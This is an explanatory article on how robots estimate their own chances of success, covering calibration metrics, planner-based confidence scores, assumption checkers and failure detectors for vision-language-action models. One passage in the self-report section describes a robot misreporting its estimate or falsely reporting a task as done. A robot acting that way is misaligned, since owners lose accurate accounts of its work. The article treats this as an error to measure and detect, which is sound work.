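# How accurately robots can estimate their own capabilities, and what limits them in new environments

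## What does it mean for a robot to know what it can do?

Robot self-assessment is a robot's own estimate of how well it will do a task, is doing it, or has done it. The literature also calls it proficiency or competency self-assessment. A robot with good estimates could turn down work it would do badly, call someone before it breaks a glass, and tell its owner accurately how the job went.

A household robot told to load the dishwasher in a kitchen it has never seen has to judge beforehand whether it will manage, during the work whether it is going well, and afterwards whether it succeeded. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, calls these a priori, in situ and post hoc assessments. The chore is a fair test because dishes sit in cluttered stacks, some are slippery or fragile, and the rack leaves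 only centimetres of room for error, according to *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, the robot company Figure's account of the same job.

Research on these questions became an organised field in 2018, when the US Office of Naval Research began funding four universities to work on them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018) announced the five-year, $7.5 million programme and quoted the roboticist Aaron Steinfeld as saying that robots were ill-equipped for all three questions. Aguirre's *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense* (2018) described the plan for the project, called SUCCESS, to build a database of robots' self-assessments and to predict future performance from past performance. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the group that worked on that project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research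 agency, announced a second programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning, in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), but it has since ended, according to DARPA's programme page, *CAML*.

### Capability

A robot's capability is what it can achieve on a stated task, under stated conditions, to a stated standard. "Can it load the dishwasher?" therefore can't be answered without specifying the robot, the task, the conditions and the standard. Suppose a robot racks 19 of 20 dishes in forty minutes and chips a glass. That would satisfy an owner who wanted a clear sink by bedtime, but not one who wanted no breakages.

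Norton and colleagues include these terms in their definition of proficiency, which is the probability and extent to which a robot will reach the goal, within a time bound, across a given range of environments, relative to a standard that the context supplies. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a delivery drone. Nobody can check a claim that the drone flies long distances with heavy packages in rough weather. A more useful claim, because it could be shown false, is that the drone operates safely over 5 miles with a 2 kg payload, at 25 knots, below 500 feet, in winds under 10 knots.

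Israelsen and colleagues also point out that the standard is set by someone else, such as a user, a company or a professional body, so the robot cannot discover it through introspection. The standard includes how many attempts the robot is allowed. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models, reports that its model π0.5 performs a variety of tasks in homes that were not in its training data but does not always succeed on the first try. Whether such a robot "can" clean a new kitchen therefore depends on whether a second try counts.

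The conditions that affect a robot's success rate include some that people would hardly think of as conditions, such as how the task is explained to the model. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*, a Physical Intelligence researcher recalls an early experiment with an air fryer that succeeded 5% of the time. After she spent about half an hour refining the explanation, the rate was 95%. This is an anecdote with no count of trials, but it shows how much a success rate can change while the robot and the chore stay the same.

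### Self-assessment, self-report and intervention

A robot's self-report is what it tells people based on its self-assessment, and the two can differ. Norton and colleagues treat them as separate stages. In their running example, a robot that fetches parts for a worker first computes a low confidence that it can pick up a bin of screws. It then tells the worker that it will probably drop the bin.

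A robot can misjudge its chance of success or misreport its estimate. For example, it may correctly estimate a 32% chance but mislead its owner by displaying "On it", or it may accurately report an estimate of 95% that is itself wrong. Either error can lead to a false success report, a statement that the task is done when it is not, and an engineer has to know which error occurred before trying to fix it. Sometimes nobody can tell, because when a language model controls the robot, the confidence it writes down may be the only estimate anyone can observe.

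The middle question, "is it going well?", covers several judgments. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models that control a simulated household agent on three of them during a task: which requirements currently hold, whether the last action made progress, changed nothing or undid something, and how the task will end. If the task is to put a key on a table, picking up the key is progress, and dropping it on the way undoes that progress. A plate can also topple out of the rack while the robot reaches for the next one, and a robot that only counts its own placements will then report eight plates when there are seven. The first two judgments have to match the state of the room at that moment, while the third has to match the final outcome, so a robot can be good at one and poor at another.

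Unlike a weather forecaster, a robot predicting its own performance causes much of the outcome through its actions. It has to predict what its movements will do to the dishes. It also has to predict interventions, when a person needs to step in to help, correct, stop or take over from it. Interventions are routine in commercial use. For example, a firm that runs order-packing robots on Physical Intelligence's models mentions its "remote intervention team" and says that a better model means less fatigue for the team.

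Suppose that out of 100 loads the robot finishes 70 alone, finishes 20 after somebody frees a jammed rack, and fails at 10. A correct estimate of its success rate is then 90% with help at hand and 70% without, and an owner who is about to leave for work needs the lower figure. It also matters who starts the intervention, because a robot that asks for help in time has at least recognised the trouble. Norton and colleagues note that the robot may ask for help or a person may step in unasked, for instance to prevent a collision. Where safety is at stake, they take a high share of human-started interventions as a sign of poorer performance.

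### What the robot has to go on

How a robot could make such a forecast depends on its policy, the rule or trained network that turns its observations into actions. Three kinds of policy matter most.

The oldest is a planner with an explicit model of the task, usually a Markov decision process. The model specifies the possible states (plate in sink, plate in gripper, plate in rack), the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

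A robot can use this model to forecast its chance of success with little extra computation. Suppose each attempt to move a plate succeeds with probability 0.90, leaves the plate in the sink with probability 0.08 and breaks it with probability 0.02. The chance of moving ten plates with one attempt each is 0.90 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the robot may retry once when a plate is still in the sink, the chance per plate rises to 0.972 and the chance for all ten to about 75%. Any errors in the model's probabilities, which were estimated in other kitchens, carry over to both forecasts.

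A vision-language-action model, such as π0.5 or Figure's Helix, has no such table. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Some of these models assign probabilities to the movements they choose. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that others, including π0.5, generate continuous motions without such probabilities. Even where the probabilities exist, they describe how strongly the network favours a movement, and it can strongly favour one that drops the plate. An estimate of success therefore has to come from an additional component.

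In the third kind, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images controls the robot. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra directs a humanoid by calling ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer, and receives the result of each call. The system tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any training data from it. Such a model will answer if asked how likely it is to succeed, but it may have little information about the robot it controls. *iAm.md* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a structured description of its robot, including a list of unknowns.

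### Calibration and discrimination

When a robot gives a task an 80% chance of success, a single attempt can hardly show whether the forecast was right, so testing requires a series of forecasts. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, if the robot is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance will succeed. Discrimination measures how well the robot gives higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail.

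Three hypothetical robots estimate their chance of success on the same 100 tasks, of which 80 succeed. Robot A gives every task an 80% chance. Robot B gives 75 tasks a 96% chance, and 72 of them succeed. It gives the other 25 a 32% chance, and 8 succeed. Robots A and B are both perfectly calibrated, because their estimates match the actual success rates. Robot C gives every task a 95% chance, so it is overconfident.

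| | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Robot B | 0 | 0.083 | 0.875 |
| Robot C | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, one sorts the forecasts into ten bins of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap between average forecast and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share p of the forecasts:

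ECE = Σ p(bin) × | success rate(bin) − average forecast(bin) |

Robot C has one occupied bin and a gap of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The measure can miss errors inside a bin because they can cancel. If half the forecasts in the top bin are 91% and come true 99% of the time, while the other half are 99% and come true 91% of the time, the measured error for that bin is zero.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Robot A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Robot B's squared differences add up to 2.88 over the 75 confident forecasts and 5.44 over the 25 doubtful ones, for a total of 8.32 over 100 tasks and a score of 0.083. A forecast has the best expected score when it equals the task's true chance of success. The score depends both on calibration and on how well the forecasts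 sort likely successes from likely failures. Neither robot has any calibration error, so B's whole advantage over A comes from sorting the tasks.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as does always forecasting the same number.

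Only Robot B's forecasts help the owner decide when to stand by. Suppose a failure takes the owner 10 minutes to clean up, while standing by takes 3 minutes and always prevents the failure. With Robot A, the expected cleanup time is 2 minutes on every task, which is less than standing by would take. The owner therefore never stands by, and spends 200 minutes cleaning up after the 20 failures. With Robot B, the expected cleanup time is 6.8 minutes on each of the 25 doubtful tasks and 0.4 minutes on each of the others, so the owner stands by only for the doubtful ones. That takes 75 minutes, and cleaning up after the three failures among the other tasks takes 30, for a total of 105 minutes, about half the time spent with Robot A.

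Huang and colleagues tested success estimates for π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which the policy succeeded about nine times in ten. A forecaster that always gave the past success rate, the real counterpart of Robot A, had a calibration error of only 0.017, compared with 0.062 for their own method. But it did worse on both AUROC (0.500 compared with 0.876) and Brier score (0.094 compared with 0.068). A low calibration error reported without a measure of discrimination is therefore weak evidence that a robot can tell its successful attempts from its failed ones.

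### Chance and ignorance

Robot B's 32% could mean that it has tried such stacks of dishes hundreds of times and succeeded in about a third of the attempts, or that it has never encountered this kind of rack and is guessing. Uncertainty that comes from chance in the world is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second. A robot that is uncertain because it lacks knowledge has reason to look closer, try a plate or ask, but if the uncertainty is pure chance, its options are to accept the risk or leave the job alone.

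In an example from DARPA's announcement where both kinds matter, a rider must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. If we read these figures as 900 successes in 1,000 tries and 98 in 99, the usual 95% confidence intervals are about 88 to 92% for the first car and about 94 to nearly 100% for the second. The second car still looks better, provided its runs took place in similar rain. If it had only ten tries and succeeded in all of them, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 69%.

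The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the robot's equipment. To a robot with only a camera, slips caused by wet plates look random, but with a moisture sensor it could predict some of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out more generally that adding a feature to the data can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible. Researchers also disagree about terms. *Position* (2025), a critique of how the field applies these ideas to language-model agents, notes that one school counts the error from an overly simple model as aleatoric because more data won't remove it, while another doesn't because a better model would remove it.

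In an unfamiliar kitchen, more data does not always reduce a robot's epistemic uncertainty, although the term is usually explained as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. Young (2026) proves this for a very simple case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In a kitchen version of that case, the new dishwasher's rack is equally likely to roll out or lock, and nothing in the robot's previous kitchens indicates which. A million more runs in those kitchens would leave the odds even, while one tug on the new rack would settle the question. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Adding a small share of data from the new setting reduces the second part slowly. If one run in a thousand comes from that setting, Young's bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter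 of the original uncertainty remains after 500 runs.

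## How can a robot estimate its chances before it starts?

Before a robot starts a task, it can base its forecast only on information it already has. Engineers have built such forecasts from a model of the task that the robot can simulate, a list of the assumptions its program relies on, and a record of how often each of its actions has worked. Researchers developed these methods between 2016 and 2024, mostly for robots with hand-written planners. The methods are now part of the field's history, but they show clearly how forecasting works because an engineer can trace every number in them to its source.

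### Simulating the task

Israelsen and colleagues call their method Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It suits a planner with an explicit model of the task, such as the Markov decision process described above. The method splits the robot's confidence into five factors, each of which answers a question about one part of its decision-making:

- Outcome assessment: if the robot follows its plan, how good are the likely results?
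- Solver quality: how good is the plan compared with one from a stronger planner?
- Model quality: does the model match the real world?
- Alignment quality: do the goals and rewards in the model express what the user wants?
- Past experience: how have this robot and others done on similar tasks?

The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. At each time step the truck can go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. It earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step it spends on the road. A human dispatcher decides whether to send the truck but cannot steer it.

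To assess the outcome, the program first computes a policy from the model. It then simulates the delivery thousands of times, drawing the movements of the truck and the gang from the model's probabilities, and records the total points of each run to get a distribution of outcomes. A person has to set the standard, the lowest acceptable total. With a standard of zero, for instance, any delivery that arrives within ten steps is acceptable, because the truck loses as many points in ten steps on the road as it gains by arriving.

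The program then calculates two averages over all the runs. G is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, with a zero for every run that falls short. L is the average shortfall, with a zero for every run that meets the standard. In its simplest form, the confidence score is:

score = (G − L) / (G + L)

It ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run exceeds the standard.

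Suppose the truck arrives after four steps in 45% of the simulated runs, for a total of 600 points, and the gang catches it after three steps in the other 55%, for a total of −1,300. With the standard at zero, G is 0.45 × 600 = 270 and L is 0.55 × 1,300 = 715, so the score is −0.45. On a map with more escape routes, the truck might arrive after five steps in 90% of runs and be caught after three steps in 10%. G would then be 450 and L 130, for a score of 0.55. The dispatcher can also change the score by changing the standard. If the delivery on the first map has to arrive within five steps, the standard rises to 500 points and the same runs on that map score −0.91.

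When Israelsen and colleagues simulated one such delivery 10,000 times, the truck arrived slightly less often than the gang caught it, and the score was below zero. The policy was the best possible under the model, so the low score came from the hard map and not from poor planning. They also compared three maps, with 1,000 runs on each. The score was −1 on the map where the truck could not get past the gang, still low on the one where only a few paths led to the goal, and much higher on the one where the truck had several ways to escape.

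A number such as −0.45 is of little use to a dispatcher, so the last step turns it into a statement. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes a user study in which dispatchers saw the scores displayed as points on a rating scale.

Two tasks can have the same score but very different chances of success, so the score is not a probability. For example, a task that ends 100 points above the standard in 96% of runs and 800 points below it in the other 4% scores 0.5, and so does a task that ends 1,080 points above the standard in 10% of runs and 40 points below it in the other 90%. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. For tasks that either succeed or fail, they recommend a version that counts runs and ignores the size of the margin. If a share p of the runs meets the standard, that version gives a score of 2p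 − 1, so the probability of success can be calculated from the score. The group has used this version with robots that learn a neural-network model of their surroundings, and reports that it produced calibrated forecasts of success and failure.

A low score can also come from a bad plan. On a large map, a planner rarely has time to examine every possible future, so it looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The solver-quality factor compares the points this planner earns in simulation with those of a trusted planner that has more computing time. A score of 1 means the two do equally well, a score near 0 means the truck's planner does much worse, and a score near 2 means it does much better. Running the trusted planner before every delivery would take too much computing time, so Israelsen and colleagues trained two neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict the trusted planner's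 average result and the spread around that average.

The first test of the score simulated both planners directly, without these networks. On a map with 13 intersections, where the trusted planner looked nine steps ahead, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead scored between 0.99 and 1.01, while one that looked a single step ahead scored 0.41. On a map with 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, planners that looked seven and ten steps ahead scored 0.37 and 0.43. A robot can therefore use the score to find out, before any real delivery, that a planner good enough for a small map is inadequate for a larger one.

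Oddly, on the larger map, the planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, well above those that looked between four and 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate planners looked just far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate and so accumulate penalties for time on the road.

The other three factors remain proposals. Assessing model quality would mean checking whether the model could plausibly have produced the events that the truck logged on real deliveries, but the truck has no such log before its first delivery in a new town. For alignment quality, Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can check whether a model covers everything the user cares about. To illustrate the past experience factor, they imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to give up chases early or to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's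 model includes neither habit, but records of other deliveries might reveal them.

These gaps matter because Israelsen and Ahmed's studies of the two working factors assumed ideal values for the other three, including a perfect model of the task. If the gang buys faster motorcycles and the model still uses the old speed, 10,000 simulated runs will produce a precise but wrong answer. The truck experiments were also entirely simulated. They show that the scores move in the right direction when the map, the planner or the standard changes, but they don't measure how often a real robot's forecasts come true.

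### Checking the program's assumptions

A robot also depends on many conditions that its planner's model leaves out, such as a camera that sends fresh images and wheels that run straight. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) proposes basing the forecast on whether such conditions hold. The robot's designers list the assumptions behind each part of its program and write a small checker for each one they can test. For a robot arm that arranges blocks on a table, the assumptions include normal brightness, nine visible blocks with no duplicates, no foreign objects, a working gripper, and a scene in which nothing moves except what the arm moves. A few other checkers measure progress, such as the time per block and the share of the work done.

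The readings alone do not reveal how much a violation matters. A slightly dim image may cost the arm nothing, while a stuck gripper ends the job. The robot learns the difference from training runs, some of them under deliberately bad conditions. At each moment of a run, the program stores the checkers' readings together with a stretch factor, which is the time the robot actually still needed divided by the time its planner expected it to need if all went well. For a new task, the program looks up the stored moments with the most similar readings and applies their stretch factors to the new plan:

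predicted total time = time already spent + planned remaining time × stretch factor

Each similar moment yields one prediction, and closer matches get more weight. The estimated probability of success is the total weight of the predictions that fall within a time limit set by a person.

Suppose the arm has 300 seconds to make 12 moves, each of which takes nine seconds under normal conditions. The planned time is 108 seconds. The five most similar moments have stretch factors of 1.2, 1.5, 2.4, 3.5 and 6, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Multiplying the planned time by each factor gives predicted times of about 130, 162, 259, 378 and 648 seconds. The first three are within the limit and their weights add up to 0.75, so the arm's estimated chance of success is 75%.

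Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots. The first, a simulated wheeled robot with an overhead camera, had to reach its charger in four mazes within time limits of 60 to 300 seconds. The researchers added noise or distortion to the image and made the wheels slow or prone to drift. They trained the estimator on two mazes and tested it on the other two, with 41 runs in each maze. The second robot, also simulated, crossed a grid while using false assumptions about the walls, its own movements or the rewards. Its training cases contained at most one false assumption and its test cases two. The third robot, a real Sawyer arm with nine blocks and a time limit of 300 seconds, made 30 training runs and 30 test runs. The researchers changed the camera's settings in two thirds of each set.

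In the four mazes, the correlation between the rate of detected violations and the time to reach the charger was 0.78 to 0.89. Early in the task, the forecasts for the wheeled robot and the arm distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. The grid robot's forecasts became good only about halfway through. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the sensors. An overhead camera shows the whole scene before anything moves, while the grid robot sensed only the cells next to it and had to travel before most checkers could produce a result. The same would hold in a kitchen, where a robot can check the light and its gripper from the doorway but not whether the rack rolls.

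The method failed in a test with a fault more severe than any in its training data. Partway through a run, the researchers damaged the wheeled robot's drive so badly that it went in circles. The checkers reported the violations at once, but the estimator kept predicting success for a long time. The wheel faults in its training runs were less than half as severe, so the most similar moments it had stored probably came from runs in which the robot still succeeded. The checkers can therefore detect that something is wrong even when the estimator has no data on how the fault will affect the robot's chances.

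The method also takes a lot of programming. The program that drove the wheeled robot had about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment added more than 2,700. Designers may be able to write fewer checkers, because many react to the same fault. Cao and colleagues found that the sensor checkers alone did nearly as well as the full set in the maze task. The researchers also left some assumptions unchecked, including the calibration of the arm's camera, and warn that identifying every assumption may be infeasible.

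### Estimating whether the estimate is right

A robot could discount its own forecast if it could tell when the forecast was unreliable. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, train a second program for this purpose. The original estimator predicts success or failure, and the second-level estimator gives the probability that this prediction is correct. It uses four features:

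- the average distance between the current readings and the most similar ones in memory;
- the probability that the original estimator gave to its own prediction;
- the time spent so far as a share of the predicted total;
- the share of the task already done.

A large distance indicates unfamiliar conditions. The estimator lacked this information when the wheeled robot drove in circles. The other features reflect how definite the original forecast was and how much of the task is left in which something could go wrong.

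The researchers used data from the wheeled robot and the Sawyer arm to compare the second-level estimator with the original one, the original one after more training, and Platt calibration, a standard correction that adjusts the stated probabilities without changing their order.

| | Wheeled robot: AUROC | Wheeled robot: calibration error | Arm: AUROC | Arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
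| Original estimator | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original, more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Original, Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second-level estimator | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

On the real arm, the original estimates were off by 24 percentage points on average. Platt calibration removed nearly all of that error but left the AUROC at 0.774, because it doesn't change the order of the estimates, so a likely failure ranked above a likely success stays there.

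The second-level estimator's AUROC of 0.948 is not directly comparable with the original estimator's 0.774, because it measures how well the program separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, rather than successful runs from failed ones. The higher figure therefore does not show that the second-level estimator fixes both problems. Cao and colleagues leave open how best to combine the two estimates into a better forecast of success. The arm's 13,844 data points are also moments taken from a few dozen runs, and moments from one run resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 13,844.

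Two of the four features, the time spent and the share of the task done, are useless for a forecast before the start because both are zero. With only the other two, the second-level AUROC fell to 0.781 for the wheeled robot and 0.759 for the arm, and the calibration errors rose to 6.9% and 12.0%. These figures cover all moments of the task, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy before it begins. They suggest that much of the second-level estimator's accuracy comes from information gathered during the task.

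### Combining the success rates of single steps

People often judge whether they can do a new job by whether they can do its parts. Someone who can chop, fry and season, for example, can probably follow a new recipe. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) gave a Nao, a small humanoid robot, a similar way to judge whether it can do a task. The robot stores each action as a script that lists the conditions that must hold before and during the action, its effects, the smaller actions it consists of, and how often it has succeeded.

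When a person asks about a goal, the program searches for a script that would achieve it. If there is none, the robot cannot do the task. If there is one with a recorded success rate, the robot reports that rate, which is 90% for a dance in the researchers' example. If the robot has only just learned the dance, the program multiplies the success rates of its seven steps: raising and lowering the arms twice, and looking left, right and forward. If each step had a success rate of 98%, the estimate would be 0.98 to the seventh power, or about 87%.

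The robot has no success rate for a basic action it has never tried, so Frasca and colleagues give that action a probability of 0.5. If one of the seven steps is new, the estimate for the dance drops from 87% to 44%, and with two new steps it drops to 23%. No evidence supports the 0.5, so with one new step the true chance could be anything from 0 to 89%, depending on how reliably the robot can perform that step. As with Robot B's 32%, a listener cannot tell whether the 44% comes from experience or from a guess. The framework also allows a range or a distribution instead of a single number, which would show the difference.

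Multiplication also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. In the dishwasher example above, a 90% success rate per plate gave a 35% chance of moving ten plates. Suppose the 90% is an average over two equally common kinds of kitchen. Each attempt succeeds 99% of the time in well-lit kitchens and 81% of the time in dim ones. The chance of moving all ten plates is then 90% in a well-lit kitchen and 12% in a dim one, for an average of 51%. The 35% estimate is too high for dim kitchens and too low for well-lit ones and for the average. To avoid this error, the robot has to record the lighting as a condition and keep a separate success rate for each kind of kitchen.

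In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, Frasca and Scheutz (2022) describe a robot that records how often each action succeeds, and how long it takes, under each set of starting conditions listed in its script. To assess a task, the robot simulates the script. At each step it checks whether the simulated situation meets the conditions for the next action, draws a result and a duration from its records, and updates the situation. It repeats the simulation many times to estimate its success rate, the expected duration and which step is most likely to fail.

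The simulation catches delayed failures, which simple multiplication assigns to the wrong step. Suppose the robot has to pick up a parts tray, drive to a desk and put the tray down. If the tray slips from the gripper at the start, the robot can still drive to the desk, since it doesn't need the tray to drive. The task fails only at the last step, when there is nothing to put down. Conversely, if the arm does not rise fully after the pick-up and no later step requires a raised arm, the simulated task continues and may count as a success.

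Frasca and Scheutz tested the method on a Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm, in a three-metre-square arena from a robotics competition. The robot first made 25 attempts to fetch each part and 25 to assemble a full tray. The researchers then compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real ones on two tasks. For fetching a large gear, they report that the simulation accurately predicted the success rate and correctly identified picking up the gear as the step most likely to fail. The predicted durations were also close to the real ones, with a divergence of about 0.3 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions.

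The divergence was 4.9 for assembling the whole tray, which takes many more steps. The robot also failed in a way the researchers had not expected, when its motion planner could not find a way for the arm to grasp the finished tray. They expect more training data to cover more such cases, but it would cover only failures that recur in training, not those that first occur in someone's home. The test was also imprecise. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%, so a forecast can be far off and still appear to agree with the results.

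The robot can use this method for new combinations of known actions and, within limits, in new places. Frasca and Scheutz point out that the robot's estimate for fetching a large gear remains valid if someone removes all the small gears from the arena, because the script for the large gear does not mention them. But estimates can be unreliable when the scripts omit something that matters. The researchers assumed good lighting, an arena free of obstacles, and parts of known size, shape and colour. If the scripts do not list the lighting, the robot will expect the same success rate in a dim kitchen as in a bright arena.

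### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What people must supply | What the robot must have done already |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized Machine Self-Confidence | A full model of the task with probabilities and rewards, a minimum score, and a trusted planner for comparison | Nothing, if people supply the probabilities |
| Assumption-alignment tracking | A list of assumptions with a checker for each, the normal duration of the task, and a time limit | Dozens of runs of the task, some under bad conditions |
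| Success rates of single steps | Scripts that list the steps and conditions of each action | Repeated attempts at each action |

Of these methods, only the success rates of single steps can give an estimate with little effort for a task the robot has never done, provided it has practised the steps. Assumption-alignment tracking is the only one that checks the actual room and the state of the robot's hardware before giving an estimate, but it needs experience of the task itself. Simulation needs no practice runs, but it depends entirely on people to supply the probabilities, which nobody has measured in an unfamiliar kitchen.

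A robot can also start with no knowledge of its competence and ask a person. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, describe a program that compares the current camera image with images of places where the robot has been. If none is similar enough, a person has to say whether the robot is competent there, and the program stores the answer and uses it for similar places. They demonstrated this on recorded images from a robot that drove through an office building and had to find people. The person judged it competent in the corridors, where people stood in plain view, and incompetent in a lab, where chairs and desks hid them. On a second tour, the program needed no help. The method requires someone who is present and judges correctly. It also relies on appearance, and two kitchens that look alike can have different dishwasher racks.

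These methods suit some robots controlled by the AI models of 2026 better than others. Vision-language-action models such as π0.5 have neither a task model to simulate nor scripts with recorded success rates. For robots controlled by a language model, the robot description in *iAm.md* restores some of the hand-written knowledge. HomeBody is the closest successor to the Nao and the Fetch, because an engineer could count how often each of its ready-made skills works and combine the rates in the same way. The forecast could also allow for retries, as in the earlier plates example, as long as failed calls break nothing, retries work as often as first attempts, and the skills report their results correctly.

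## How can a robot tell during a task that it is failing?

Once a robot starts a task, it receives evidence that was unavailable for any earlier forecast, such as the rack sticking, a plate slipping, or the job taking twice as long as usual. A failure detector is a program that monitors a running policy for such evidence and warns when the task is likely to fail.

### Comparing observations with predictions

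A robot with an explicit model of its task can check the model's predictions as it goes. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes an algorithm for this. Before starting, the robot simulates the task and stores the probabilities of what it should observe at each time step. It also uses the simulated outcomes to compute its confidence, much as the doughnut truck does, and reports the result. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction. If the gap is too large, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position and reports a new confidence. Otherwise it keeps the old estimate, which saves computing time.

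The algorithm measures the gap with a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations that were less likely than the actual one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the robot seeing no craters, 0.20 to one, 0.07 to two and 0.03 to three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so seeing two craters would trigger a reassessment but seeing one would not.

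In a test of the algorithm, a simulated robot delivers supplies after a disaster to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damage the robot, and enough hits end the delivery. Dust zones degrade its sensors and disturb its movement. The robot compares the craters and dust zones within ten squares of it to those it expected, so it can reassess before it reaches them and head for a safer destination.

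The researchers ran 100 deliveries under each condition. When the map stayed correct, a robot that reassessed its chances during the delivery did as well as one that assessed them only at the start, and both did better than one that chose its destination at random. When the researchers moved the obstacles at step 10 without updating the map, the reassessing robot completed significantly more deliveries than the other two. In another test, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

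The robot's internal simulation matched its world exactly except for the outdated map, so running the simulation again could give the right answer. A damaged wheel would be harder to account for. An index that tracked the robot's position would trigger a reassessment, but the new simulation would still use an undamaged wheel and might predict success, much as Cao and colleagues' estimator predicted success while their robot drove in circles.

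Vision-language-action models have no explicit task model, so there are no such predictions to check. But they badly need monitoring, because they succeed on 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and only 30–60% of attempts at new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025).

One method is to raise an alarm whenever the robot's camera images look unlike those from successful runs. But *VLA-FAIL* (2026) points out that unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure, and that some failures occur without any visible anomaly. A household robot using this method might raise an alarm in every new kitchen. Researchers have therefore looked for signals more closely related to failure.

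### Reading the network's internal activations

As a vision-language-action model processes an image, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. *SAFE* uses a small program, called a probe, to compute a failure score from the activations in the final layer, just before the model produces a movement. One version of the probe scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, while a recurrent version processes the moments in sequence. Both are trained on successful and failed runs, without anyone having to mark when a failed run went wrong.

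The method relies on failures in different tasks producing similar activations inside the network. In one model, the activations from failing runs of several tasks fell in the same region. One run began normally and entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

To test this, the researchers withheld some tasks from the probe's training. The recurrent version's AUROC, which here measures how reliably it scores failed runs above successful ones, averaged 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77 on held-out ones across four combinations of model and simulated benchmark. On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, no detector tested exceeded 0.64 on held-out tasks. The researchers suspect that failures of such varied tasks have less in common. Another possible reason is that the arm's policy received no extra training for its 13 tasks, whereas the policies in the LIBERO simulations had already trained on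 that benchmark, so its held-out tasks were new only to the detector.

A probe can also do without failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, train a probe on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe's estimate is 80%, the robot is behind by 0.3, and the detector raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold. The researchers compared this probe with other detectors on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures:

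| Detector | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE, moments scored separately | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| Novelty of activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
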